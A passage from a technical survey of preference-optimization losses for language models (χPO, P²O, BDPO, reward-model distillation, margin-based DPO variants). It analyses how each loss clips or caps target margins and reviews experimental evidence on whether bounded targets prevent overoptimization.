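The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last term penalizes distance from the reference policy. Their relative strength depends on the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss in the table. DPO should therefore need about twice the β for the same regularization. The hinge has no curvature at zero, so the approximation gives it no regularization until the margin reaches the hinge's limit.

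In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the squared and truncated quadratic losses worked best at a β of about 1 and the others at about 10, with similar peak quality. The approximation cannot fully explain this difference, because it predicts equal regularization for the exponential and squared losses, whose best values of β differed tenfold. The shape of the loss at larger margins must matter too.

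### The clip in chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) combines a limit on each pair with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy. Let a and b be the factors by which training has multiplied the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so that h = log a − log b. The loss is

L = −log σ(clip[β(a + log a − b − log b)])

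Without the clip and the separate terms a and b, this is the DPO loss. The terms a and b come from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and repeating DPO's derivation. True rewards range from 0 to R_max, so two of them can differ by at most R_max. The clip limits the difference in implicit reward to between −2R_max and 2R_max, so it does not affect the correct policy.

If R_max = 1, a pair loses its gradient when the implied probability of the preferred answer reaches 88%. The clip works in both directions, so a pair that the model misranks by more than 2R_max has no gradient either, and training on that pair can no longer correct the error.

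Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's policy is nearly as good as any comparison policy that the data cover well. They measure coverage by C, the average of π/π_ref over answers from the comparison policy π. With n pairs, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C/n)

V_max is the largest difference in implicit reward that any candidate policy assigns to two answers. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might produce, including bad ones.

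The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both answers in a pair come from the reference policy, that the trained model can represent the optimal policy, and that β suits the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues also show that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

The guarantee is weakest for near-deterministic preferences. With R_max = 1, no answer can beat another more than 73% of the time. Allowing an answer to win 99% of the time requires R_max = 4.6, which raises e^(2R_max) from 7.4 to about 9,900. The number of pairs needed to keep the same guarantee grows with the square of this factor, so it rises more than a millionfold. According to Huang and colleagues, this exponential dependence is intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

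The clip limits differences in implicit reward, while the chi-squared term determines how much a given difference can change the probabilities. If β = 0.05, R_max = 1 and the rejected answer's probability stays fixed, χPO has multiplied the preferred answer's probability by about 37 when it reaches the clip's limit. With the same clip, DPO would have multiplied it by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. But the chi-squared term does little to stop probabilities from falling, because b is negligible beside log b when b is close to zero. Under either method, a pair could also reach the limit if the rejected answer's probability fell to almost nothing.

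An example from Huang and colleagues makes the difference clearer. A prompt has one common answer with a reference probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the remaining answers have a reward of 0. Suppose each rare answer has a probability of 0.05% and the dataset contains 1,000 pairs. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in it, in which case the data cannot show which one is good. If the fitted rewards have them the wrong way round, the two methods produce these policies at β = 0.05:

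| | Probability of common answer | Probability of worthless rare answer | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The clip has no effect here because the fitted rewards differ by at most 1, well inside the limit of 2. Both methods use the same fitted rewards, so all of χPO's advantage comes from the chi-squared term. DPO would also do well in this case with a larger β. At β = 0.15, it would put 94% of its probability on the common answer. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which no value of β makes DPO do well.

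They then tested χPO on summarization with Pythia-1B. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates below are averages over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

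The best results of χPO and DPO are about equal. As with PAR in reinforcement learning, the main benefit of χPO is that training can go wrong in fewer ways, though it still lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from stronger regularization, which a larger β would also have given DPO.

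Huang and colleagues expect the clip to improve performance in practice, whereas Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, think it mainly gives a slightly tighter theoretical bound. They keep the clip but replace the logarithmic loss with the squared error of the predicted preference probability, which never exceeds 1. For a single pair, this is the Savage loss with χPO's implicit reward in place of DPO's. They want to limit the harm from corrupted labels, and they prove that the method keeps χPO's dependence on C when an adversary controls a fraction of the labels, though with an added error that depends on that fraction.

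### Clipping each update

PPO uses another kind of clip, which limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, apply it to offline training in a method called P²O. For each batch of pairs, the algorithm saves a copy of the current policy, π_old, and then takes three gradient steps. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the implicit rewards of the two answers, and let c⁺ and c⁻ be the ratios π/π_old of their probabilities. DPO's loss depends on r⁺ − r⁻. P²O replaces this difference with the smaller of

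c⁺r⁺ − c⁻r⁻ and clip(c⁺)r⁺ − clip(c⁻)r⁻

The clip keeps each ratio between 0.85 and 1.15. A separate KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference over the whole run.

Clipping is meant to stop an answer from contributing any gradient once its ratio leaves the allowed range. This works in PPO because the ratio multiplies a fixed advantage, so the clipped term is constant. In P²O, the ratio multiplies an implicit reward that depends on the policy. When c⁺ exceeds 1.15, the paper's formula gives a clipped term of 1.15 · r⁺, and training can still increase r⁺, even though the paper's text describes the gradient as zero.

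While the ratios are within range, the gradient that lowers the rejected answer's log-probability is proportional to 1 + log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)). This factor reaches zero once the answer has lost 63% of its reference probability and then turns negative, so training starts to raise the rejected answer's probability again. For a 200-token answer, a 63% loss requires the log-probability to fall by an average of only 0.005 per token. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat the factor as close to 1. The same factor applies to the preferred answer, so if its probability has fallen by more than 63%, training lowers it further.

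Even if the clip did remove the gradient, it would not bound the margin over a whole run, because π_old moves with the policy. The running clip on rewards in PPO had the same flaw. If an answer's probability rose by the full 15% on each of 100 visits, it would end up about 1.2 million times as high. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the clip limits only the change per update.

They also propose PKTO, which compares each answer's implicit reward with the current batch's average for preferred answers. The published formula would raise the rejected answer's probability along with the preferred one's, so the results presumably come from code with a different sign.

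The experiments used three models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters and three datasets, with only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs each. The main measure was how often the model gave the preferred answer in a test pair the higher implicit reward, which does not show whether the model writes better answers. P²O beat DPO in six of the nine combinations, tied in one and lost in two. It lost with the two larger models on Orca, a reasoning dataset, scoring 63% against DPO's 77% and 73% against 80%. The paper nevertheless states that P²O and PKTO took the top two places throughout. With 100 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of four to five points, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

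The evidence on stability is mixed too. On HH-RLHF with the smallest model, the KL divergence per token was 0.87 for P²O and 1.13 for DPO, but IPO also had 0.87 without clipping. PKTO had the lowest value, 0.41.

Removing the clip from P²O raised the divergence to about 61 and cut accuracy to 48%, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that clipping is the essential stabilizer. But the divergence of ordinary DPO, which has no clip, stayed at 1.13, so the clip mainly corrects an instability that the ratios c⁺ and c⁻ introduce. The correction can fail. With five gradient steps per batch instead of three, the divergence exceeded 60 even with the clip.

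### Bounding the rejected answer's influence

Bounded-DPO (BDPO) limits only one side of the margin. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, start from the fact that DPO can reduce its loss as far as it likes by driving the rejected answer's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. They replace the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of the trained model and the reference policy:

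π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λπ(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x)

With a and b again standing for the changes in the two probabilities, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β[log a − log(λb + 1 − λ)])

At λ = 1 this is DPO, and at λ = 0 the rejected answer drops out. With λ = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the quantity in square brackets, whereas under DPO it adds infinity. The gradient on the rejected answer also shrinks as b approaches zero, so the effect resembles a smooth clip on that answer's log-ratio.

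The table shows what this changes for two ways of tripling the odds. In both, the preferred answer starts at 0.02 and the rejected one at 0.04. The last three columns give the quantity that each loss multiplies by β, before any clipping. A higher value means a lower loss.

| Preferred answer ends at | Rejected answer ends at | DPO | χPO | BDPO, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 0.69 |
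| 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.10 | 1.30 | −0.61 |

χPO favors the outcome in which the preferred answer gains probability, and BDPO rates the other as worse than no training at all, since its starting value is zero.

This gives the preferred answer a floor. Cho and colleagues prove that if training begins at the reference policy and every step lowers the loss, then

π(y⁺ | x) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁺ | x)

With λ = 0.5, the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a single pair. When a model trains on many pairs in small batches, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so this lower bound does not hold for every pair.

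BDPO has no comparable ceiling. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the best policy gives the preferred answer probability 1 and the rejected answer probability 0. As in DPO with unanimous labels, β does not affect this optimum. A pair that looks certain because it has only one label therefore still pushes the policy toward complete certainty. BDPO may even encourage the model to memorize preferred answers, because once lowering the rejected answer's probability barely reduces the loss, the only way left to reduce it is to raise the preferred answer's probability.

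A long training run shows both effects. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 passes over about 640 pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probabilities of both answers, while BDPO raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. The KL divergence from the reference policy reached 372 with DPO and 177 with BDPO. Even 177 is more than ten times the divergence at which Wang and colleagues' raw-reward policy was already repeating its advice, although Cho and colleagues describe BDPO as closely aligned with the reference.

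In more ordinary training runs of one to three passes, BDPO scored higher than DPO on two benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | BDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction following (IFEval) | 25.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following (IFEval) | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.5 | 30.0 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and training length for each method. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so gains of less than two points are within sampling error. But BDPO beat DPO on both benchmarks at every value of λ they tried with the smaller model, which makes a small but real advantage more plausible.

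## Separate targets for each pair, taken from a reward model

IPO uses the same target margin for every pair, however strong the preference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* calls this too rigid. The target always implies a 62% chance that the preferred response wins, so it exaggerates weaker preferences and understates stronger ones. With β = 0.1, a 55% preference corresponds to a margin of 2 and a 99% preference to a margin of 46, but IPO's target is 5 for both.

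The exaggeration applies only to individual labels. If the model treats many similar close pairs alike, 55% of the labels pull the margin toward +5 and 45% toward −5, so the margin settles at 0.5, well below 2. Averaging does not help clear pairs in the same way, because IPO's best margin is only 4.9 even when 99% of labels agree. IPO is designed to compress clear preferences, so the objection is that it may compress them too much.

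Giving every pair the same target can also make the targets inconsistent with each other. If the only labels are "A beats B" and "B beats C", a target of 5 for each pair puts A ahead of C by 10. Fisch and colleagues point out that adding the label "A beats C" should increase confidence in A's lead over C, but under IPO it reduces that lead to 6.7.

### Ranking errors that a fixed target cannot correct

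All these margins measure change from the reference policy, so a pair can reach its target while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Suppose the reference policy favors the rejected answer by 8 nats (units of natural log-probability), which makes it about 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one. If IPO reaches its target of 5, the rejected answer is still ahead by 3 nats, which makes it about 20 times as probable. A gap of 8 nats is not extreme, since it amounts to only 0.04 nats per token between two answers of 200 tokens each.

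Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that such errors are common. They measured ranking accuracy, or how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the open preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset with several human votes per pair, two models trained with DPO each scored 42%, or 53 to 54% after adjusting for answer length. The adjustment matters because preferred answers are often longer, and longer answers are usually less probable.

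The researchers also used DPO to train models of three sizes on HH-RLHF. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had misranked. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order.

DPO puts a pair in the right order once h exceeds the reference policy's lead for the rejected answer. With β = 0.1, the pair's loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.371 if that lead is 8 nats, and to 0.007 if it is 50 nats. DPO can eventually order both pairs correctly because its margin has no ceiling, but IPO's target is too small for either. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest a larger target for all pairs, or a separate target for each pair that depends on the reference policy. The original SLiC-HF hinge already has a limit that depends on the reference policy. With δ = 1, that limit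 is h = 9 for the 8-nat pair.

However, a wrong ranking is not always a training failure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimal RLHF policy can also rank a pair wrongly. Its log-odds for the preferred answer are the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference policy favors the rejected answer by 8 nats and β = 0.1, the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only when the reward gap is above 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% preference. For weaker preferences, the KL penalty of reversing the ranking outweighs the gain in reward, so the optimal policy still favors the rejected answer.

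Yang and colleagues go further and argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy ranks every pair correctly. DPO's derivation does not need that condition. Its formula for the reward gap holds whichever answer the optimal policy ranks first, so with the true preference probabilities the two methods still have the same optimum. They propose adding constraints that favor the labeled order. These constraints require the largest changes on pairs where the reference policy disagrees most with the label, and some of those labels may be wrong.

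Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect guide to the quality of a model's writing. In tests by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed near the reference policy, but further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The practical case for separate targets is therefore that they can correct rankings when the evidence for a preference is strong, without forcing every pair into its recorded order.

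### Regression on reward-model scores

Fisch and colleagues take each pair's target from an explicit reward model. Their method, reward-model distillation, trains the policy to minimize

L = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh)²

Here h is the log-ratio margin of y₁ over y₂. The loss is zero when the difference in implicit rewards equals the difference in the reward model's scores, so the target is

h = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

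With β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.2 gives a target of 2, and a gap of 2.2 gives a target of 22. As in IPO, training reduces any margin that exceeds the target.

The targets for different pairs are always consistent, because A's score advantage over C is its advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. A flexible enough policy can therefore meet them all at once. Under IPO, adding the comparison between A and C made this impossible.

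Developers need preference labels only to train the reward model. They can then run the regression on any pair of answers, in either order. They score the answers once, before policy training, and the reward model can be larger than the policy.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes this loss is also the optimal RLHF policy for the same reward and β. The optimal RLHF policy satisfies the target equation for every pair, so its loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same odds between every two answers as the optimal policy, and since probabilities sum to one, the two policies must be identical. The proof requires a finite, deterministic reward and a reference policy that gives every possible answer some probability. The training pairs must also cover every prompt and every pair of possible answers, which no real dataset does. If the data has only two answers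 per prompt, the loss fixes the odds between them but not their combined probability.

IPO is a special case, up to a factor of two in β. If the reward is 1 for the recorded winner and 0 for the loser, the target is 1/β, which is twice IPO's usual target at the same β, so the two losses match if IPO uses half the β.

### Several possible reward models

Distillation also copies the reward model's mistakes. To limit the damage, Fisch and colleagues consider a set of plausible reward models. For each one, they measure how much a policy improves on the reference policy and subtract the KL penalty. They then look for the policy whose lowest result across the set is highest. A set that is too small may contain no good reward model, but if the set is too varied, almost any change scores badly under at least one model, so the policy stays close to the reference.

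They derive a practical loss from this objective:

L = minᵢ L_distill(rᵢ) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term uses whichever reward model the policy currently fits best, chosen separately for each batch. The second term, with weight γ, provides the caution. It is a penalty that averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's answers, and it becomes large when the trained policy almost stops producing an answer that the reference policy often gives.

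The derivation relies on a theorem that the worst-case optimum is the optimal policy for one reward model in the set, the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference. The theorem requires the set to include weighted averages of its members, so it can fail for a finite set. For example, if the set contains only two reward models that give exactly opposite scores, the worst-case optimum is the reference policy, which is optimal for their average but for neither model alone. In practice, the loss is better understood as distillation with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy's answers.

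The same penalty can give ordinary DPO a finite target. In a simplified analysis of one pair, Fisch and colleagues weight the penalty by β/α and find that the best margin is log(α − 1)/β. This equals conservative DPO's target when ε = 1/α, so with α = 10 and β = 0.1 both targets are about 22.

### Tests with biased preference data

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues built summarization datasets in which length was a misleading sign of quality. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The 20% set made shorter summaries look preferable, although the oracle preferred longer ones overall.

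The policies and reward models all started from a small PaLM 2 model. Fisch and colleagues compared four methods of their own with two baselines, DPO and IPO:

| Method | Source of the targets or labels | Extra KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO and IPO | Biased labels | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | Biased labels | Yes |
| Distilled DPO | One reward model trained on the biased labels | No |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO | The same single reward model | Yes |
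| Ensemble DPO | Five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases | Yes |

In the ensemble's subsets, the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80% of the time. The researchers trained each policy for 10,000 steps and measured its average oracle score relative to the starting model. They tuned β for each method on validation data, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants and seven from 0.01 to 25 for IPO. Tuning each method separately makes the comparison fairer than using the same β for all of them.

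When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests that the reward model's targets mattered more than the extra penalty.

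The ensemble helped partly because its reward models were chosen to correct a known bias. On data that favored short summaries, the policy usually matched reward models trained on data that favored long ones. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement. Distillation from a single reward model is stronger evidence for the general method, since that model was trained only on the biased labels. But the judge was also a reward model trained on comparisons from the same task, so it may have favored policies that learned from another reward model.

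Without added bias in the preference data, the gains were small. On a dataset of helpful conversations, a Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge preferred the ensemble's answers to the starting model's in 65.8% of cases, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of cases and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won and lost 48.2% each. Replacing labels with reward-model scores therefore helped mainly when the preference data were misleading.

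### Why the targets are finite

A reward model gives every answer a finite score, so the gap between two answers' scores is finite even when every label on the pair agrees. DPO's best margin for such a pair would be infinite. The gap can still become large, because a reward model that trains for longer on pairs it can rank perfectly can keep widening their score gaps. A gap of 4.6 gives a target of 46 at β = 0.1, and doubling the gap doubles the target.

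According to Azar and colleagues, the gaps stay moderate in RLHF because regularized reward models underfit the labels. A reward model also shares its parameters across all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit a pair's gap even when its own labels agree.

Distillation applies the same protection offline. It first fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the policy, whereas DPO does both in one step. Developers can choose a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons and then fix its scores, which set the target margins. Further training brings the policy's margins closer to those targets without changing them.

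The summarization results are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate underfitting as the cause. Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 pairs, or about six passes through 30,000 pairs, far more than the single pass Lambert describes as usual. Fisch and colleagues did not vary how strongly they regularized the reward model, so the advantage could also come from better generalization or from learning how strong each preference is.

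### Capping the scores before regression

Developers can limit the targets more directly by transforming the scores before distillation. Fisch and colleagues' equivalence result holds for any finite, deterministic reward, including one with a cap. With a transformation g, the target becomes

h = (g(r(x, y₁)) − g(r(x, y₂)))/β

With full coverage, minimizing the squared loss gives the same policy as RLHF with the transformed reward. This is the most direct way to apply reward capping in offline training.

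The table shows the target margins for four pairs at β = 0.1. Each score is relative to one reference answer, and the hard ceiling is 3.

| Scores of the two answers | Raw score | Hard ceiling | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 3 | 20 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 and −1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4.6 |
| −3 and −5 | 20 | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 and −5 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 9.9 |

The first three pairs have the same raw gap, but a transformation can give them different targets depending on how good the answers are. IPO's uniform target would be 5 for every pair in the table if each had one label favoring the higher-scoring answer.

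PAR estimates the win rates that IPO's derivation replaces with labels, so distilling PAR scores uses an estimate of IPO's original target. Unlike IPO, this does not require both answers to come from the same distribution, because the errors no longer need to cancel across pairs. The log-sigmoid reward can also be distilled this way, although IPO's derivation does not yield an offline loss for it.

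The squared loss is another reason to limit the scores, because its gradient is proportional to the distance from the target. A raw score gap of 20 initially produces a gradient ten times as large as a gap of 2. Under PAR, no two scores can differ by more than 1. Developers can also compute all the scores before training starts, so the limits cannot rise with the policy as they did under the running clip in PPO.

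Fisch and colleagues say that reward shaping and other remedies for overoptimization are harder to apply offline than online. DPO and IPO have this problem because they learn from labels without computing an explicit score. Distillation removes the obstacle by using a reward model again, and Fisch and colleagues present it as a way to narrow the gap between online and offline methods. But their experiments used unshaped scores, so the results do not show whether a cap improves distillation or which transformation works best.

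Capping the scores does not correct a reward model's ranking errors, and it can prevent training from correcting some of the reference policy's ranking errors. PAR's target for a pair cannot exceed 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1. At that β, if the reference policy favors the rejected answer by 8 nats, the target can reverse the ranking only if the estimated win rates differ by more than 0.8. A lower β would allow more reversals, but would also let the policy move further on every other pair.

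### Adaptive weights without a ceiling

Several methods use reward gaps to treat pairs differently but keep DPO's logistic loss. *Margin Adaptive DPO* first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

w = σ(c · g)/σ(g)

Here g is the reward model's score gap in favor of the recorded winner. The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. The paper states that the best margin satisfies βh = c · g when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these gaps. The method therefore exaggerates close preferences relative to the reward model's scores, so it differs from IPO more in letting the target vary between pairs than in pushing close pairs apart less.

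Changing a pair's weight does not give it a finite target. If the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever positive weight is used. Even when labels are split in the proportions the reward model predicts, the stated formula does not hold for pairs with a large reward gap g. To keep gradients stable, the method resets the weight to 1 when a label goes against the reward gap and the gap is larger than a threshold. The best value of βh is then log(σ(c · g)/σ(−g)), which is never more than 0.69 below g. With a threshold of 7, g = 8 and c = 0.5, the target is 7.98 instead of the intended 4.

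The method still performed well in summarization tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model judged 1,000 held-out examples twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68 points against IPO and 31 to 35 points against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. It was 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch.

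An ablation compared parts of the method with the model before preference training:

| Method | Net win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 42 to 45 points |
| Weaker signal on clear pairs only | 48 to 52 points |
| Stronger signal on close pairs only | 80 to 83 points |

Most of the gain came from pushing harder on close pairs. This counts against the idea that IPO fails because it exaggerates weak preferences. But part of the gain may come from weaker regularization. In the paper's stability test, c is 4 at very small gaps, which gives a close pair the margin that DPO would give it at one-quarter of the β. The search for β covered only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so it did not test whether DPO would have improved with β below 0.01.

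### Margins inside the logistic loss

A margin can also go inside DPO's logistic loss:

L = −log σ(βh − m)

The loss keeps pushing the margin past m, even though m is often called a "target margin". Adding m means that the gradient fades only at a larger gap, and with unanimous labels the minimum is still at infinity. The table compares the push on βh under DPO, a logistic loss with m = 2, and squared regression with a target of 2. Positive values widen the margin and negative values reduce it.

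| Current βh | DPO | Logistic loss, m = 2 | Squared loss, target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.88 | +4 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.02 | +0.12 | −4 |
| 6 | +0.002 | +0.02 | −8 |

At βh = 2, the loss with the added margin pushes about four times as hard as DPO, while squared regression has stopped.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* proposes γ-PO, which sets m separately for each pair during training. It raises m when the policy's own implicit rewards are far apart and lowers it when they are close, on the assumption that close pairs have less reliable labels. *Margin Adaptive DPO* does the opposite. γ-PO also penalizes uneven margins to keep them from collapsing.

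The experiments applied γ-PO to SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probability per token, a fixed margin and no reference policy. Across four models, γ-PO improved results by an average of 4.4% on two benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the ordinary win rate rose by only one point. Each training pair contained the best and worst of five answers, as scored by a strong reward model. *Margin Adaptive DPO* used human comparisons with a range of confidence ratings, so its close pairs may have contained more useful information than those used for γ-PO. The two sets of results do not settle whether training should generally strengthen or weaken close preferences.

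Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current margin as m for the stronger pair. The loss exploded without a limit on these margins, so they clip m to between 0 and a fixed maximum and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The clip limits only m, and the loss still pushes the stronger pair's actual margin up after it passes m.

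In most of their tests, Chittepu and colleagues took preference strength from UltraFeedback's numerical scores. With Llama-3.2-3B, one way of choosing the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about eight points over the nearest baseline. Choosing them at random led the model to write better answers but gave lower accuracy. When a language model judged preference strength instead, only the written answers improved. They attribute the trade-off to training that improves the ranking of weak preferences but worsens the ranking of strong ones.

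Human strength ratings can supply m directly. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) also divide βh − m by a learned scale for each prompt. They keep the scale between 1/2 and 2, which limits how sharply the loss responds around m but does not cap the margin itself. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of answers, too few to identify a separate scale, so a small network estimates it from features shared across prompts. The scale may reflect uncertainty among annotators, but also errors in the models used to fit it.

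In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged by a reward model, a version that also adjusts for answer length beat DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on a set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on a set of 800. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. This version combines strength ratings, prompt scales and length adjustment, so these results do not show how much the margins contributed.

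*ξ-DPO (2026)* uses a finite target. It starts from SimPO and divides the difference between two answers' average log-probabilities by the sum of their absolute values. The resulting ratio lies between −1 and 1, and training minimizes its distance from a chosen value, ξ. For averages of −1.0 and −1.2 per token, the ratio is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. The same ξ applies to every pair, but it corresponds to a larger log-probability difference when both answers are less probable. The ratio contains no reference policy, so the target limits the gap between the two answers but not how far training moves either one from its starting probability.

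## Tests on language models: does a bounded target prevent overoptimization?

If a finite target prevents overoptimization, a model trained with IPO should keep its quality as training continues, while a model trained with DPO gets worse. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (the hinge loss with a reference policy) on summaries of Reddit posts. Training too far could make the summaries worse under all three losses. They worsened least under IPO, but much of its advantage may come from comparing the losses at the same β.

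### Three losses on Reddit summaries

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised training on the task, each model trained for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers tried seven values of β for every combination of loss and model size, for a total of 63 runs, and saved checkpoints during training. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

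Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs with a low β did best a quarter of the way through the data, after which the KL divergence kept growing while the summaries got worse. That quarter was only about 180 updates, and the learning rate took 150 updates to reach its full value.

This early decline does not fit the usual argument for IPO very well. That argument concerns the end point of training, where DPO's best margin is infinite for a pair with unanimous labels. But in a single epoch each pair contributes to only one update, so repeated updates on the same pair cannot keep widening its margin. The decline must come from what the model learns across many pairs, such as a general preference for longer summaries. A target for each pair limits that kind of learning only indirectly.

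At the same β, IPO ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC and lost less quality. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy, and its quality began to decline almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model was better and more stable. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline.

SLiC behaved much like DPO, which is surprising if limiting the margin protects IPO, because SLiC's hinge loss limits the margin too. Perhaps few pairs reached that limit in one epoch, so the loss would have kept pushing to increase the margin at full strength for almost all of training.

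Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, using GPT-4's win rate in place of the true score. The typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the logarithmic curve. The two curves that fitted well fall at different rates after the peak. If R is the gain over the starting model, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence under the logarithmic curve, but at four times under the quadratic in d. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish how steep the fall is.

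The usual training metrics did not show where the win rate peaked. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred summary was closely related to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were somewhat related across model sizes because larger models were both more accurate and better at writing, but they were not related among models of the same size. A low IPO loss means that most margins are near their target, but it does not show that the win rate is still at its peak.

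The implicit rewards of the smallest model followed answer length much more closely than those of the two larger models, which may be one reason it declined so early. But adding a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

The researchers also found a rise and fall with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF. They ran that test only for DPO and SLiC, so IPO's better results in this study come from one model family and one task.

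### Equal β and equal KL divergence

Comparing IPO and DPO at the same β favors IPO because it regularizes more strongly than DPO, even on ordinary pairs. A larger β would also keep DPO closer to the reference policy. Evidence that IPO resists overoptimization would have to show that its answers are better than DPO's when both policies have moved the same distance from the reference.

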